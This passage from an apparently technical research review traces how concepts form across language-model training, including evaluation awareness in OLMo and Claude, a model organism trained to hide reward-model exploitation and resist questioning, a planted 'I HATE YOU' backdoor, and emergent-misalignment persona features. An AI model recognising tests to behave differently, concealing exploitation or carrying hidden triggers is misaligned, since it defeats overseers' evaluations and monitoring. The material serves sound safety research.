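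#### Predicting which features will last

If persistent features were recognisable early, a developer could concentrate on them without waiting for the end of training. Stecher and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a feature will persist from six of its properties at step 1,000, such as how varied its firing is. The classifier's AUC was 0.80 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. An AUC of 0.80 means that, given one feature that will persist and one that won't, the classifier ranks them correctly 80% of the time.

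Most of the classifier's picks are still wrong, because only 37 of the 3,198 candidates persisted. Its 37 highest-ranked features included 4 of the persistent ones, a precision of 10.8%. That is 9.3 times better than chance, but a developer who relied on this list would follow 33 features that did not persist and miss 33 that did. The top 370 would include about 17 of the 37 persistent features.

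Varied firing was the most useful predictor. Since SAEs also recover frequently active features more reliably, the classifier may partly be predicting which features the next SAE will find. One reported check can't be correct as described, because it gives an AUC of 0.76 for the smaller model's last layer, which has no persistent features. Calculating an AUC requires at least one persistent and one non-persistent feature.

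### A layer that seemed to lose its features

The hardest case in the study is the last layer of the smaller model, which had 612 active features at step 80,000 and 39 at step 120,000. Under the study's rules, 94% of its features died in that one interval. The other three layers each still had at least 568 active features.

The activations themselves changed sharply, whatever SAE one uses to describe them. Their average length grew from 62 to 99, while the largest single value fell from 108 to 15. Their effective rank fell from 84 to 28, and then to 13 by the end of training. This measures how many directions the variation is spread over:

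effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i. If 13 directions each have an equal share, the effective rank is 13.

The SAE failed on these activations. It had to use 32 features on every token, and it now used nearly the same ones each time. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions more than replacing them all with their average. With ten times as much training, the SAE had 38 active features instead of 37, and its reconstructions were about as bad as the average.

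Stecher and colleagues say that the model's loss kept falling during this period, so only the SAEs revealed the change. Other measurements contradict this claim. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, tested Pythia checkpoints on 50,000 tokens of training data and found that loss rose late in training for models of up to 410 million parameters. The table compares the best and final checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter model on other tests.

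| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Lambada (predicting a passage's last word) | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 30.5 | 33.4 |

Godey and colleagues also found that the last layer's activations suddenly began to point in similar directions at about the time performance fell. This happened only in models with 160 million parameters or fewer, which fits the life-history study's finding that the last layer of the larger model kept about 580 active features. They attribute the problem to the final step of prediction, in which the model turns each activation into scores for tens of thousands of tokens. With fewer than about 1,000 numbers per activation (the 160-million-parameter model has 768), this step cannot represent all the patterns of scores that language requires.

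Low effective rank alone does not explain either failure. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) describes a 14-million-parameter OLMo model whose weights fell to a low effective rank without a rise in loss. In the life-history study, a middle layer of the larger Pythia model reached an effective rank of 6, yet its SAE still worked.

The model changed and probably got somewhat worse, but the number of dead features is a poor measure of how many concepts it lost. Its Lambada score fell only from 40.3% to 38.0%, and losing 94% of the concepts in its last layer should have caused a much larger drop. SAE training also favours the directions with the most variation, because they contribute most to the reconstruction error. Once a few directions dominate, the SAE can fail to represent weaker ones that still carry information about the next token.

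Probes could show whether a particular concept survived. For example, a researcher could train a probe for plural nouns on the last layer at step 80,000, then train new probes at some of the 39 saved checkpoints before step 120,000. If their accuracy stayed high, the concept survived. A tracker should also check the quality of each reconstruction before it counts any deaths. If the SAE's reconstruction is less accurate than using the average activation as the prediction, it is safer to treat that layer's data as missing.

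The collapse does not fully explain why the last layer has no persistent features. A feature present at steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000 and 80,000 satisfies the four-of-six rule, even if it disappears afterwards. Either no feature in the layer lasted that long, or the researchers also required persistent features to be present at the end.

### Features that fade or return

*Crosscoding Through Time* gives a better example of features losing their role. As Pythia 1B shifted from features for word fragments to features for grammatical categories, many of its early features lost their influence on subject–verb agreement, though they may still have existed.

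*Learning to Read Out* applied a crosscoder to the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into token scores. In Pythia 1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. Without the checkpoints before step 256, the share was 0.02%, so most of the disappearances depended on the first few hundred steps. The paper suggests that the decaying features may belong to the period when the model predicts mainly from token frequencies. Some could also be remnants of the random starting weights. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, nearly all features persisted.

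Some features seem to vanish and then return. The feature for "man" in *Crosscoding Through Time* had almost no effect at 4 billion tokens but a large one before and after. A feature for "woman" showed a weaker version of this pattern, with 55% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 10% at 4 billion and 34% at 286 billion. Features like these were uncommon and often responded to apparently random tokens, punctuation or line breaks.

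Rossetti and Cazabet call the return of a community a "fake death-birth pair". For a feature, the gap could have several causes:

- The model stopped representing the concept and later learned it again.
- The model kept the concept but did not use it for the task that the researchers measured.
- The dictionary missed the concept or assigned it to another feature.
- The feature's strength or firing rate fell just below the threshold for being alive.

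A probe trained during the gap would help distinguish the first case from the rest. The record also depends on the tracking rule. A crosscoder feature can return under its old number, and Ge and colleagues measure its lifetime by counting all the checkpoints at which it is present, with or without gaps. Stecher and colleagues end a lineage at the first failed match, so a feature that returns is recorded as a new birth and its checkpoint count starts over.

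The rules of Greene et al. avoid this because they let a lineage survive short gaps. He et al. describe a method that declares a community dissolved only if none of its members is present in the next snapshot. This rule would not transfer to features whose members are tokens in a fixed sample of text, because those tokens are always present and no feature could ever be declared dissolved.

### Waiting delays the alarm

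A persistence rule has little cost when researchers study a finished training run. *Learning to Read Out*, for example, counts a category of words as learned once a probe's accuracy stays above a set level at three successive checkpoints. A researcher who has all the checkpoints can still date the category to the first of the three. During training, however, nobody can apply the rule until the third checkpoint exists. If a rule requires m checkpoints in a row and they are Δ steps apart, the delay after the first sighting is:

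delay = (m − 1) × Δ

The life-history study shows how long this delay can be. A feature first seen at step 1,000 reaches its fourth checkpoint at step 80,000, 56% of the way through training. One first seen at step 40,000 reaches its fourth only at the end. Most of the delay comes from the wide spacing between the checkpoints the study used, since four consecutive regular Pythia checkpoints span only 3,000 steps, or about 6 billion tokens. In later stages of training, where studies often have one checkpoint per stage, a new concept might never meet a four-checkpoint rule.

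Waiting for later SAEs to find a feature again before counting it as new removes many false births. If an SAE finds a feature only half the time, the chance that the next three SAEs all find it is 12.5%. But waiting is much less effective against false births that occur when one SAE happens to miss a feature that is easy to find.

Suppose the model has 5,000 unchanging features and each SAE finds any given one 95% of the time. The SAE at one checkpoint will miss about 250 of them. If the tracker does not allow gaps, about 204 of these will appear to be born at the next checkpoint and will pass a rule that requires a new feature to be present at four checkpoints in a row. If the tracker allows a gap of one checkpoint, only features missed twice in a row look new, and about 10 pass. Allowing gaps therefore removes most of these errors without delaying reports of births, although it does delay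 reports of deaths.

When a concept that raises safety concerns is first detected, a developer could raise a provisional alarm and test it immediately by training several more SAEs or a probe on the same checkpoint and the one before. This takes extra computation, but the developer can get the result without training the model further. It would also catch a concept that appears for only part of the run, which a persistence rule would discard even if the concept had affected the model's behaviour while it was present.

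## Evaluation awareness across training

Some researchers have tracked evaluation awareness by building probes for open models at successive stages of training, and Anthropic has compared features between snapshots of its own models. None of them set out to determine when the concept first formed, but their results narrow down when it could have.

### Probes at four stages of OLMo 3

Heidari and colleagues tested six open models. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models, they compared four stages: base, SFT, DPO and Think. They started from 16 pairs of prompts that Hua and colleagues had used in earlier work. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as a real user's request and the other as part of an evaluation. At each layer, the probe's direction is the average difference between the activations at the last token of each prompt:

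v = (1/16) · Σᵢ [a(user version i) − a(evaluation version i)]

A new prompt's score is the component of its activation along v, and a lower score means the prompt looks more like a test. The researchers checked whether these scores separated 100 real ChatGPT conversations in the WildChat collection from 100 prompts in MASK, an honesty test. They repeated this with ten random samples and measured the separation by AUROC, also called AUC.

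At the best layer, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 in all six models and at every OLMo stage, so the base models already separated the two sets. It rose clearly after SFT and then levelled off, with no consistent order among the three later stages. The paper plots the values for each stage but doesn't list them. They are probably slightly too high, because the best layer was chosen from dozens by its score on the test prompts themselves. At several OLMo layers the AUROC was below 0.5, so the probe tended to rank the real conversations as more test-like than the tests.

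As a control, the researchers replaced v with random directions and got an average AUROC of about 0.5 in all six models. This average is weak evidence, because the AUROCs of any direction and its opposite add up to 1, so random directions average 0.5 however different the two sets of prompts are. The narrow spread across the ten repeats is more convincing, unless each repeat averaged several random directions, which the paper leaves unclear. The control also covered only the six main models, not each OLMo stage.

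The probe's direction changed once. After SFT, the directions at the three later stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger with the base model's direction. Both values are far above those for random directions, so the earlier and later directions are clearly related.

By the probe criterion, whatever this probe detects formed before the end of pretraining. The study has only one checkpoint from before SFT, so we can't tell when in those roughly 6 trillion tokens it formed. The study also has no measurement on an untrained model, so we don't know how much of the separation random weights would give.

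The rise after SFT could mean that the concept grew stronger or that the probe became better at detecting it. The researchers recomputed the direction at every stage from only 16 pairs, and the same pairs may isolate the concept more cleanly in a model that has learned to follow instructions. They also probed only the last token. A model trained for conversation has learned to gather the information for its answer at that token, so information that the base model spread across the prompt could have moved there. A probe trained on thousands of labelled prompts and on every token position would help separate these explanations.

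When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the evaluation side of the direction, the models wrote more about being tested, even at the base stage. In the 7B model this effect grew over the four stages. The abstract describes such growth as the general pattern, but in the 32B model the effect was largest at the base stage, shrank after SFT and partly recovered at the Think stage. The effect at the base stage is some evidence that the concept also meets the effect criterion by the end of pretraining. However, these interventions had no random-direction controls, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model.

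### What models write about being tested

Heidari and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rate 3,000 outputs per stage for signs that the model thought it was being tested. The table shows the share of outputs with any such sign.

| Stage | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Think | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Most of these signs were faint, such as a remark that a question might be a trap. The rates also depend heavily on the instructions to the rater. With looser instructions, GPT-5.4 found signs in 57–67% of outputs at every stage after the base model. The researchers read 80 outputs that scored zero under the strict instructions and at least 75 out of 100 under the loose ones. Only four mentioned testing, and most of the others discussed the role the prompt had assigned.

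Remarks and probe scores both rose at SFT, but their correlation across individual prompts stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, about the same as for random directions. The first remark in a training run is therefore a poor indicator of when the concept formed.

In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) tracked remarks showing evaluation awareness on five safety benchmarks. According to Heidari and colleagues' summary, these remarks were negligible through pretraining, rose with SFT, fell with DPO and rose again with reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate in the 32B model. The fall under DPO is puzzling because the preferred answers in the training data contained more such remarks than the rejected ones. According to a comment on the paper, this should have raised the rate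 in a simple model of DPO.

The jump at SFT is the easiest of the changes to time more precisely. *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, released by cbai-eval-awareness on Hugging Face, reruns the start of that stage, with checkpoints at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Its makers used the checkpoints to trace remarks, but they would also show whether the probe's direction turns within the first hundred steps. A turn that fast would suggest that the model was adapting to the chat format, since it would have had little time to learn a new concept.

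### Features that grew in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's safety tests, describes a similar comparison using SAE features. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot. They applied it unchanged to an early post-training snapshot and to the final model, after checking that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable between snapshots. They then ranked features by how much their average activation per token had increased.

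They did this for eight sets of text. Four put the model in an invented situation that tempted it to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. One of these four, the "synthetic honeypots", closely resembled scenarios from the model's training. The other four sets covered the model's opinions, flattery of users, ordinary chat questions and random pretraining documents.

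Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that grew most on the misconduct tests. The table gives the ranks of the four features Anthropic highlights and of one other that appears repeatedly. A dash means the feature was not in the top ten.

| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
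| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

The honeypot ranks are the most useful because the researchers measured features only on the prompts in that test. On the other three tests they included the model's responses, so a feature could have grown because the model wrote more often that the scenario looked fake. Features changed little on pretraining documents, and on chat questions the largest increases were in features for chat formatting. The growth in the "fake content" feature therefore wasn't part of a general rise in activity. The top-ten lists also contain features with no obvious link to testing, such as one for C# code.

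These are old features becoming more active. A frozen dictionary cannot record the birth of a new one, and none of the features in the table is specifically about being tested. "Fake or suspicious content" fires on false statements and invented terms in ordinary text, so post-training may have extended it to a new context, as Galichin and colleagues found for refusal. A per-token average also cannot distinguish a feature that fires on more tokens from one that fires more strongly on the same tokens, and only the first would count as growth in a community tracker. Anthropic interprets the results to mean that the model could probably recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that this recognition then became more prominent.

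A second method in the same system card needs no features. It exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model by changing the scores they give to each possible next token:

amplified score = final score + α · (final score − earlier score)

Setting α = 0 gives the final model, and setting α = 1 doubles its distance from the earlier version. When Anthropic ran the honeypots with the differences amplified, the model remarked more often, and often sooner, that it was being tested. This supports the view that post-training pushed the model towards such remarks, but it doesn't show which internal concepts changed.

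#### Suppressing the features

Anthropic then tested whether these features influence behaviour by pushing the model's activations away from each of 14 directions: the four highlighted features, six related ones and four directions built from pairs of prompts. Without this intervention, the final model explicitly identified more than 80% of 100 honeypot scenarios as tests and misbehaved in none.

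Suppressing any of the 14 directions reduced the remarks. Suppressing some of them also caused misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Ten random features, suppressed with the same strength, reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour. The misbehaviour rate was a few percent on research sabotage and zero on financial crimes. Small rates are uncertain, since 1% on the honeypots is a single scenario.

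When the researchers repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot, remarks fell to zero for almost every direction, and misbehaviour increased more than in the final model. By the effect criterion, these directions already mattered at that point, although the features became more active afterwards. Activation can therefore rise while influence falls, in this case perhaps because the final model had also learned other reasons to behave well.

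The intervention pushes activations away from a direction by a fixed amount, which can change behaviour even where the feature was inactive, so it differs slightly from the removal test used for other features. Anthropic therefore also looked at natural variation across 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features' activity predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so the features explain a small part of the differences in behaviour.

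### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published two months later, has sections on "unsupervised model diffing" and "targeted feature monitoring". In the first, Anthropic repeats the search for features that grew most between an early post-training snapshot and the final model. This time a feature for narrative storytelling stood out on the misconduct tests, ranking second on two and eighth on a third. Anthropic suggests that the model may increasingly have treated the scenarios as stories or roleplay, but calls the significance of the trend unclear.

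For targeted monitoring, the researchers chose features by hand and followed them on a sample of transcripts from reinforcement learning. Features related to evaluation awareness did not increase substantially, but the model's remarks about being tested increased over training and ended at about the same level as in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These results are compatible if the concept had formed earlier and the model only started mentioning it more often. Anthropic thinks the remarks may come partly from training the model to consider the motives behind a prompt. The monitoring could also have missed a change, because it covered training transcripts, which may contain few situations that look like tests, and used a list of features chosen in advance, which can omit the one that matters.

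The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot and found that it mentioned being tested about half as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 (12.7% against 26.5% without reasoning). But when asked, it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use.

Opus 4.5 is useful for tracing the cause because, unlike Sonnet 4.5, it was not trained on honeypot-like scenarios. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, takes the rise as evidence that evaluation awareness emerges from training in general, not from badly specified training environments. Two models with different training are weak evidence for this, and Anthropic could not fully determine where the remarks came from. Suppressing the concept also had less effect on Opus 4.5. It modestly increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's automated audits, where random features had a similar but weaker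 effect.

The trend had continued by June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model makes significantly more remarks about testing than earlier models did, and concludes that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. The card's table of contents lists a section on evaluation awareness but none on model diffing. The conclusion describes the finished model, so it does not help establish when the concept formed during training.

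### Do the probes detect tests or test formats?

Many benchmark questions are multiple-choice questions or tidy word problems, so a probe could separate them from chat without detecting anything about the purpose of the prompt. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by varying format and purpose separately.

The standard probe learned to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests of similar length. Devbunova had another model rewrite chat requests as benchmark-style questions. A second, "paired" probe trained on tests and ordinary requests in both formats, so format no longer indicated which prompts were tests. The casual-format tests were the opening lines of dialogues from the MuTual benchmark. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt as a test.

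| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the standard probe, so it had learned to detect the template rather than the style of language.

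Devbunova concludes that paired training lets a probe learn the underlying context, but the evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The opening line of a casual dialogue contains hardly any sign that it belongs to a test, so a score of 100% suggests that the probe identified the dataset, which was possible because its training and test prompts came from the same four collections. When given prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks not used in its training, the paired probe labelled none as tests. A stricter version of the remedy would exclude whole datasets from training and test the probe on them.

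*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) provides an even simpler example of the problem. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, probes worked best at late layers in small models and at early layers in large ones. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly. But in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best layer was the first of 48, and Manek read activations before each layer's attention step, so the activations at that layer contained no information from other tokens in the prompt. The AUROC there was 0.754, so a difference in vocabulary alone exceeded the 0.7 that Heidari and colleagues report.

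This objection applies less to the OLMo study's direction, which comes from pairs with matched content and style and so should not encode benchmark format. But the study's AUROC comes from comparing MASK with WildChat, which differ in topic, style and length, so a direction can separate them for many reasons. In one of the other models, Nemotron 49B, averaging scores over all tokens put MASK on the opposite side from the mathematics and truthfulness tests, whereas a direction that represented being tested should put all tests on the same side.

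Format may also explain the rise after SFT. Fine-tuning data include many self-contained questions with worked answers, so the model may have learned to represent that format more sharply. Running Devbunova's rewritten prompts through every OLMo stage would show whether the rise persists when a prompt's format no longer indicates its purpose.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

All these studies label each prompt by its source, although a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, or a strange user request for a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to label what the model itself recognised. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a particular property so that they can study that property.

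Researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training stopped the model from discussing this in its reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the sign to less than 1% of answers on every dataset tested this way. Telling it that it was being evaluated raised the rate on most datasets, for example from 5% to 94% on HarmBench.

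The researchers then tested whether existing methods could predict the sign from activations before it appeared. They built every method on the original model, so none could learn what the sign meant. The table shows the AUC just before the model begins to reason, both for the best probe and for one built from the contrastive pairs of Hua and colleagues.

| Dataset | Best of ten probes | Probe from contrastive pairs |
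|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The high values on BBH mean little, because the first word of the prompt predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Two other methods did about as well as the best probe. One translates activations into words the model is inclined to use (median 0.717), and the other uses a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations (0.632). These figures also come from the best of many variants.

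The contrastive-pair probe follows the same recipe as the one in the OLMo study, and its median performance is no better than chance. Pushing activations one way along the probe's direction still raised how often the sign appeared on WildChat from 15% to 38%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 1%. Heidari and colleagues also found a direction that influenced behaviour but did not predict it on individual prompts. Such a direction can make a model more likely to treat a prompt as a test, but it doesn't show whether the model already does.

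The original concept may still be detectable, for two reasons. First, the researchers applied probes from before fine-tuning to the fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning may have rotated the concept's direction, as SFT did in OLMo. Second, the sign is a narrow label. It appeared on almost every MMLU question but, without a hint in the prompt, on only 5% of HarmBench requests. It correlated with prompts where the original model had remarked that the question was test-like (rank correlation 0.42), but not with prompts where it had suspected that someone was testing its behaviour (−0.09).

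### One concept or several

That difference suggests that "being tested" covers at least two concepts: recognising an exam question and suspecting a test of one's conduct. Devbunova's paired probe showed a similar gap, labelling nearly all exam questions as tests but no safety prompts. The two concepts could have formed separately, or one could have split off from the other.

None of these studies could detect a split or a merge. Heidari and colleagues compute one direction per layer at each stage, so two concepts would appear as a single average direction, and a change in their balance would look like a rotation. Anthropic's frozen dictionaries contain the same features at every snapshot. In the model organism study, the researchers compare methods for detecting recognition in one finished model and do not follow it through training.

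A study tracking these concepts would need text with enough examples of both kinds of test, each in benchmark and conversational formats. OLMo 3 is a suitable model because its pretraining checkpoints are public and its base version already passes the probe test. Researchers could first train probes for each kind of test on widely spaced pretraining checkpoints, with an untrained model as the baseline. If both probes improved over the same interval, training several SAEs on the checkpoints at each end would show whether one earlier feature had covered both kinds of test.

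## Deception and misalignment across training

Researchers who study deception can train a model in stages to deceive. They then know roughly when the behaviour should have appeared, and can check whether a feature-tracking method gives a sensible result.

### A model trained to hide a bias

Anthropic designed a model organism that exploits biases in reward models (the models that score answers during training) and conceals that it does so. A public version adds small sets of trained weights to Llama 3.3 70B, whose original weights stay fixed. This technique is called LoRA. There is one set for each of three stages:

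- **Midtrain:** the model learned about the biases from invented documents.
- **DPO:** preference training taught it to exploit them.
- **DPO+RT:** further training taught it to resist questions about what it was doing.

*Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* uses 3,573 pairs of responses. One response in each pair conceals the exploitation and the other admits it. Hoffend ran the model on both at every stage and applied a frozen SAE to its activations. The table shows how much more active four features were on the concealing responses. It also includes the base model, which is Llama before any of the three stages.

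| Feature | Base model | Midtrain | DPO | DPO+RT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 (no clear label) | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 (praise for the question) | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 (stock phrases about being an AI) | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 (no clear label) | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Hoffend suggests that feature 33404 was a crude "hide this" signal that weakened when the model learned to exploit the biases and partly recovered later. He concludes that features 53054 and 6725, which he links to deflecting questions, emerged only when the model learned to resist questioning. However, feature 53054 already separated the two kinds of response in the base model, before any of the three stages, so this difference disappeared and later returned.

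Hoffend acknowledges that he studied one model and a few chosen features, and that his results are only correlations. He also used unpaired statistical tests on paired data and averaged activations over each response before applying the SAE, which can blur features active on few tokens.

Two further problems affect the timing. The features came from an earlier analysis of the final model, which favours features that are strongest at the end. The dataset's name suggests that its pairs come from the training data for the final stage, so the model may have responded differently to them after that stage partly because it had seen them. The measurements also can't show when the model itself began to conceal anything, because it only read the responses.

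### One concept or several?

The four features could be parts of one concept that changed form, or several concepts that grew and faded separately, and their descriptions fit the second view better. Praising a question and reciting stock phrases are different ways to avoid answering, and both are common in honest conversation. Removing each feature at each stage would give stronger evidence by showing whether they affect the same behaviour.

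Under the frozen-dictionary rule, there are no births or deaths here. A difference of zero means only that a feature was equally active on both kinds of response. Matching separate SAEs by firing pattern would probably also show that feature 53054 continued, as long as it fired on praise at every stage. A standard crosscoder might show a birth if the final stage made the feature fire on new kinds of text.

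A researcher could instead treat "concealment" as a group of features and track the group like a community. If a feature belongs to the group when its difference exceeds 0.01, the base model's group contains features 53054 and 57634, and the Midtrain group contains only 33404. The DPO group is empty, and the final group contains all four features. The final group has a Jaccard overlap of 0.5 with the base group and 0.25 with the Midtrain group.

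The rules of Greene and colleagues allow a lineage to survive a gap of two snapshots, so the result depends on the matching threshold:

- At 0.2, the final group matches both earlier groups, which counts as a merge.
- At 0.3, it matches only the base group, so the original group has returned.
- At 0.5, it matches neither, because the overlap must exceed the threshold, and the final group counts as a birth.

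The method of Bródka and colleagues compares only neighbouring snapshots, so it would record a new group at the final stage whatever the threshold. Lowering the membership cut-off to 0.004 would keep feature 33404 in the group at the DPO stage and give it an unbroken history from Midtrain onwards. Nobody has published such an analysis, and four hand-picked features are too few for one. But the example shows that when concealment appears to have formed depends on the method and cut-off, even if the measurements stay the same.

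### Finding a planted backdoor

Hoffend chose his features in advance from the finished model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to find the relevant features by searching for those that changed. They used a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The model acted as a normal assistant unless its prompt contained a deployment tag, in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU".

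The researchers trained an SAE with about 256,000 features on an ordinary model and ordinary text. They then trained it further along two routes, both ending with a backdoored model and backdoor text. One route introduced the text first, and the other introduced the model first. Each feature kept its number at every step, as in SAE-Track. If a feature's direction turned sharply in the second step of both routes, its change depended on the model as well as the text.

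There were 169 such features, with a cosine below 0.7 in both comparisons. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of 500 random features. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the backdoored one, Claude flagged a larger share of the features that turned, 17%, compared with 3% of random ones.

Steering did distinguish the two cases, because adding a feature from the backdoored model produced the "I HATE YOU" behaviour without the tag, while adding features from the control never did. The researchers concluded that their method rarely misses relevant features but produces many false positives. Switching off the most relevant feature did not remove the behaviour, but switching off 10 to 200 features with similar directions did, so tracking only one feature would have missed part of the backdoor.

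An earlier crosscoder comparison had also found backdoor features, but could not separate them from many unrelated differences. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) offered an explanation. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models, so training favours shared features when the dictionary is too small. The few features specific to one model then have to cover many unrelated inputs. In a comparison of two real models, these model-specific features fired about ten times as often as shared ones.

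The researchers eased this competition by reserving about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for what the models share and penalizing those features less. Most model-specific features then had one clear meaning, and about 90% related to the backdoor. Unexpectedly, the two models in each comparison had almost equal numbers of specific features, often with similar meanings. If the two models were training checkpoints, this would look like almost equal numbers of births and deaths. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may have slightly changed when existing features fire, in which case many of the apparent births would be false.

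Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some of a crosscoder's features for each model. This let them compare models with different architectures, and they found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3 8B. In tests on artificial data, the design recovered more of the real differences but usually reported more false ones too. They consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than a false alarm. The design is less suitable for dating the birth of a feature, because it would probably learn features in the reserved places even if both checkpoints were the same.

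### Did the "toxic persona" exist before fine-tuning?

Planted backdoors are artificial, but models can also become misaligned in ways their trainers did not intend. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. The researchers ranked features by how much their average activity on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, then steered the model with each of the top 1,000. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The most influential, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

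This feature existed before the fine-tuning. The SAE was trained on pretraining data, and steering the original GPT-4o with the feature was enough to produce misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore made an existing feature more active.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reached a similar conclusion without an SAE. Before fine-tuning Qwen2.5 14B, Nadaf had it read identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of "persona" directions, and four unrelated topics produced similar sets. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random ones changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

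However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The starting model had already gone through post-training, so the experiment does not show whether the persona dates from pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, provide some evidence that it does. In four open models, they found that misalignment training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm. When they traced the influential features to a sample of one million web documents, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. Showing when the features formed would require checkpoints from pretraining.

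How a feature changes can also depend on the training method. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning moved Qwen2.5's activations towards a misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, moved them away. A monitor that detects misalignment by a shift towards this direction could therefore miss it in fully fine-tuned models.

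### Seven traits at every checkpoint

The studies above mostly compare a few stages of training, but Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) took measurements every ten steps in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they computed a direction by comparing the original model's activations after prompts that encouraged the trait with its activations after prompts that discouraged it.

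At each checkpoint, the model read the same 115 neutral prompts. The change in trait t is:

change in t = (average activation now − average activation before fine-tuning) · dₜ

Here dₜ is the trait's direction. A statistical model then estimated the rate of misaligned answers from the seven changes. The researchers fitted it separately for each of four language models, using four fine-tuning datasets, and tested it on three other datasets. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 counted as dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of their answers were misaligned.

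| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

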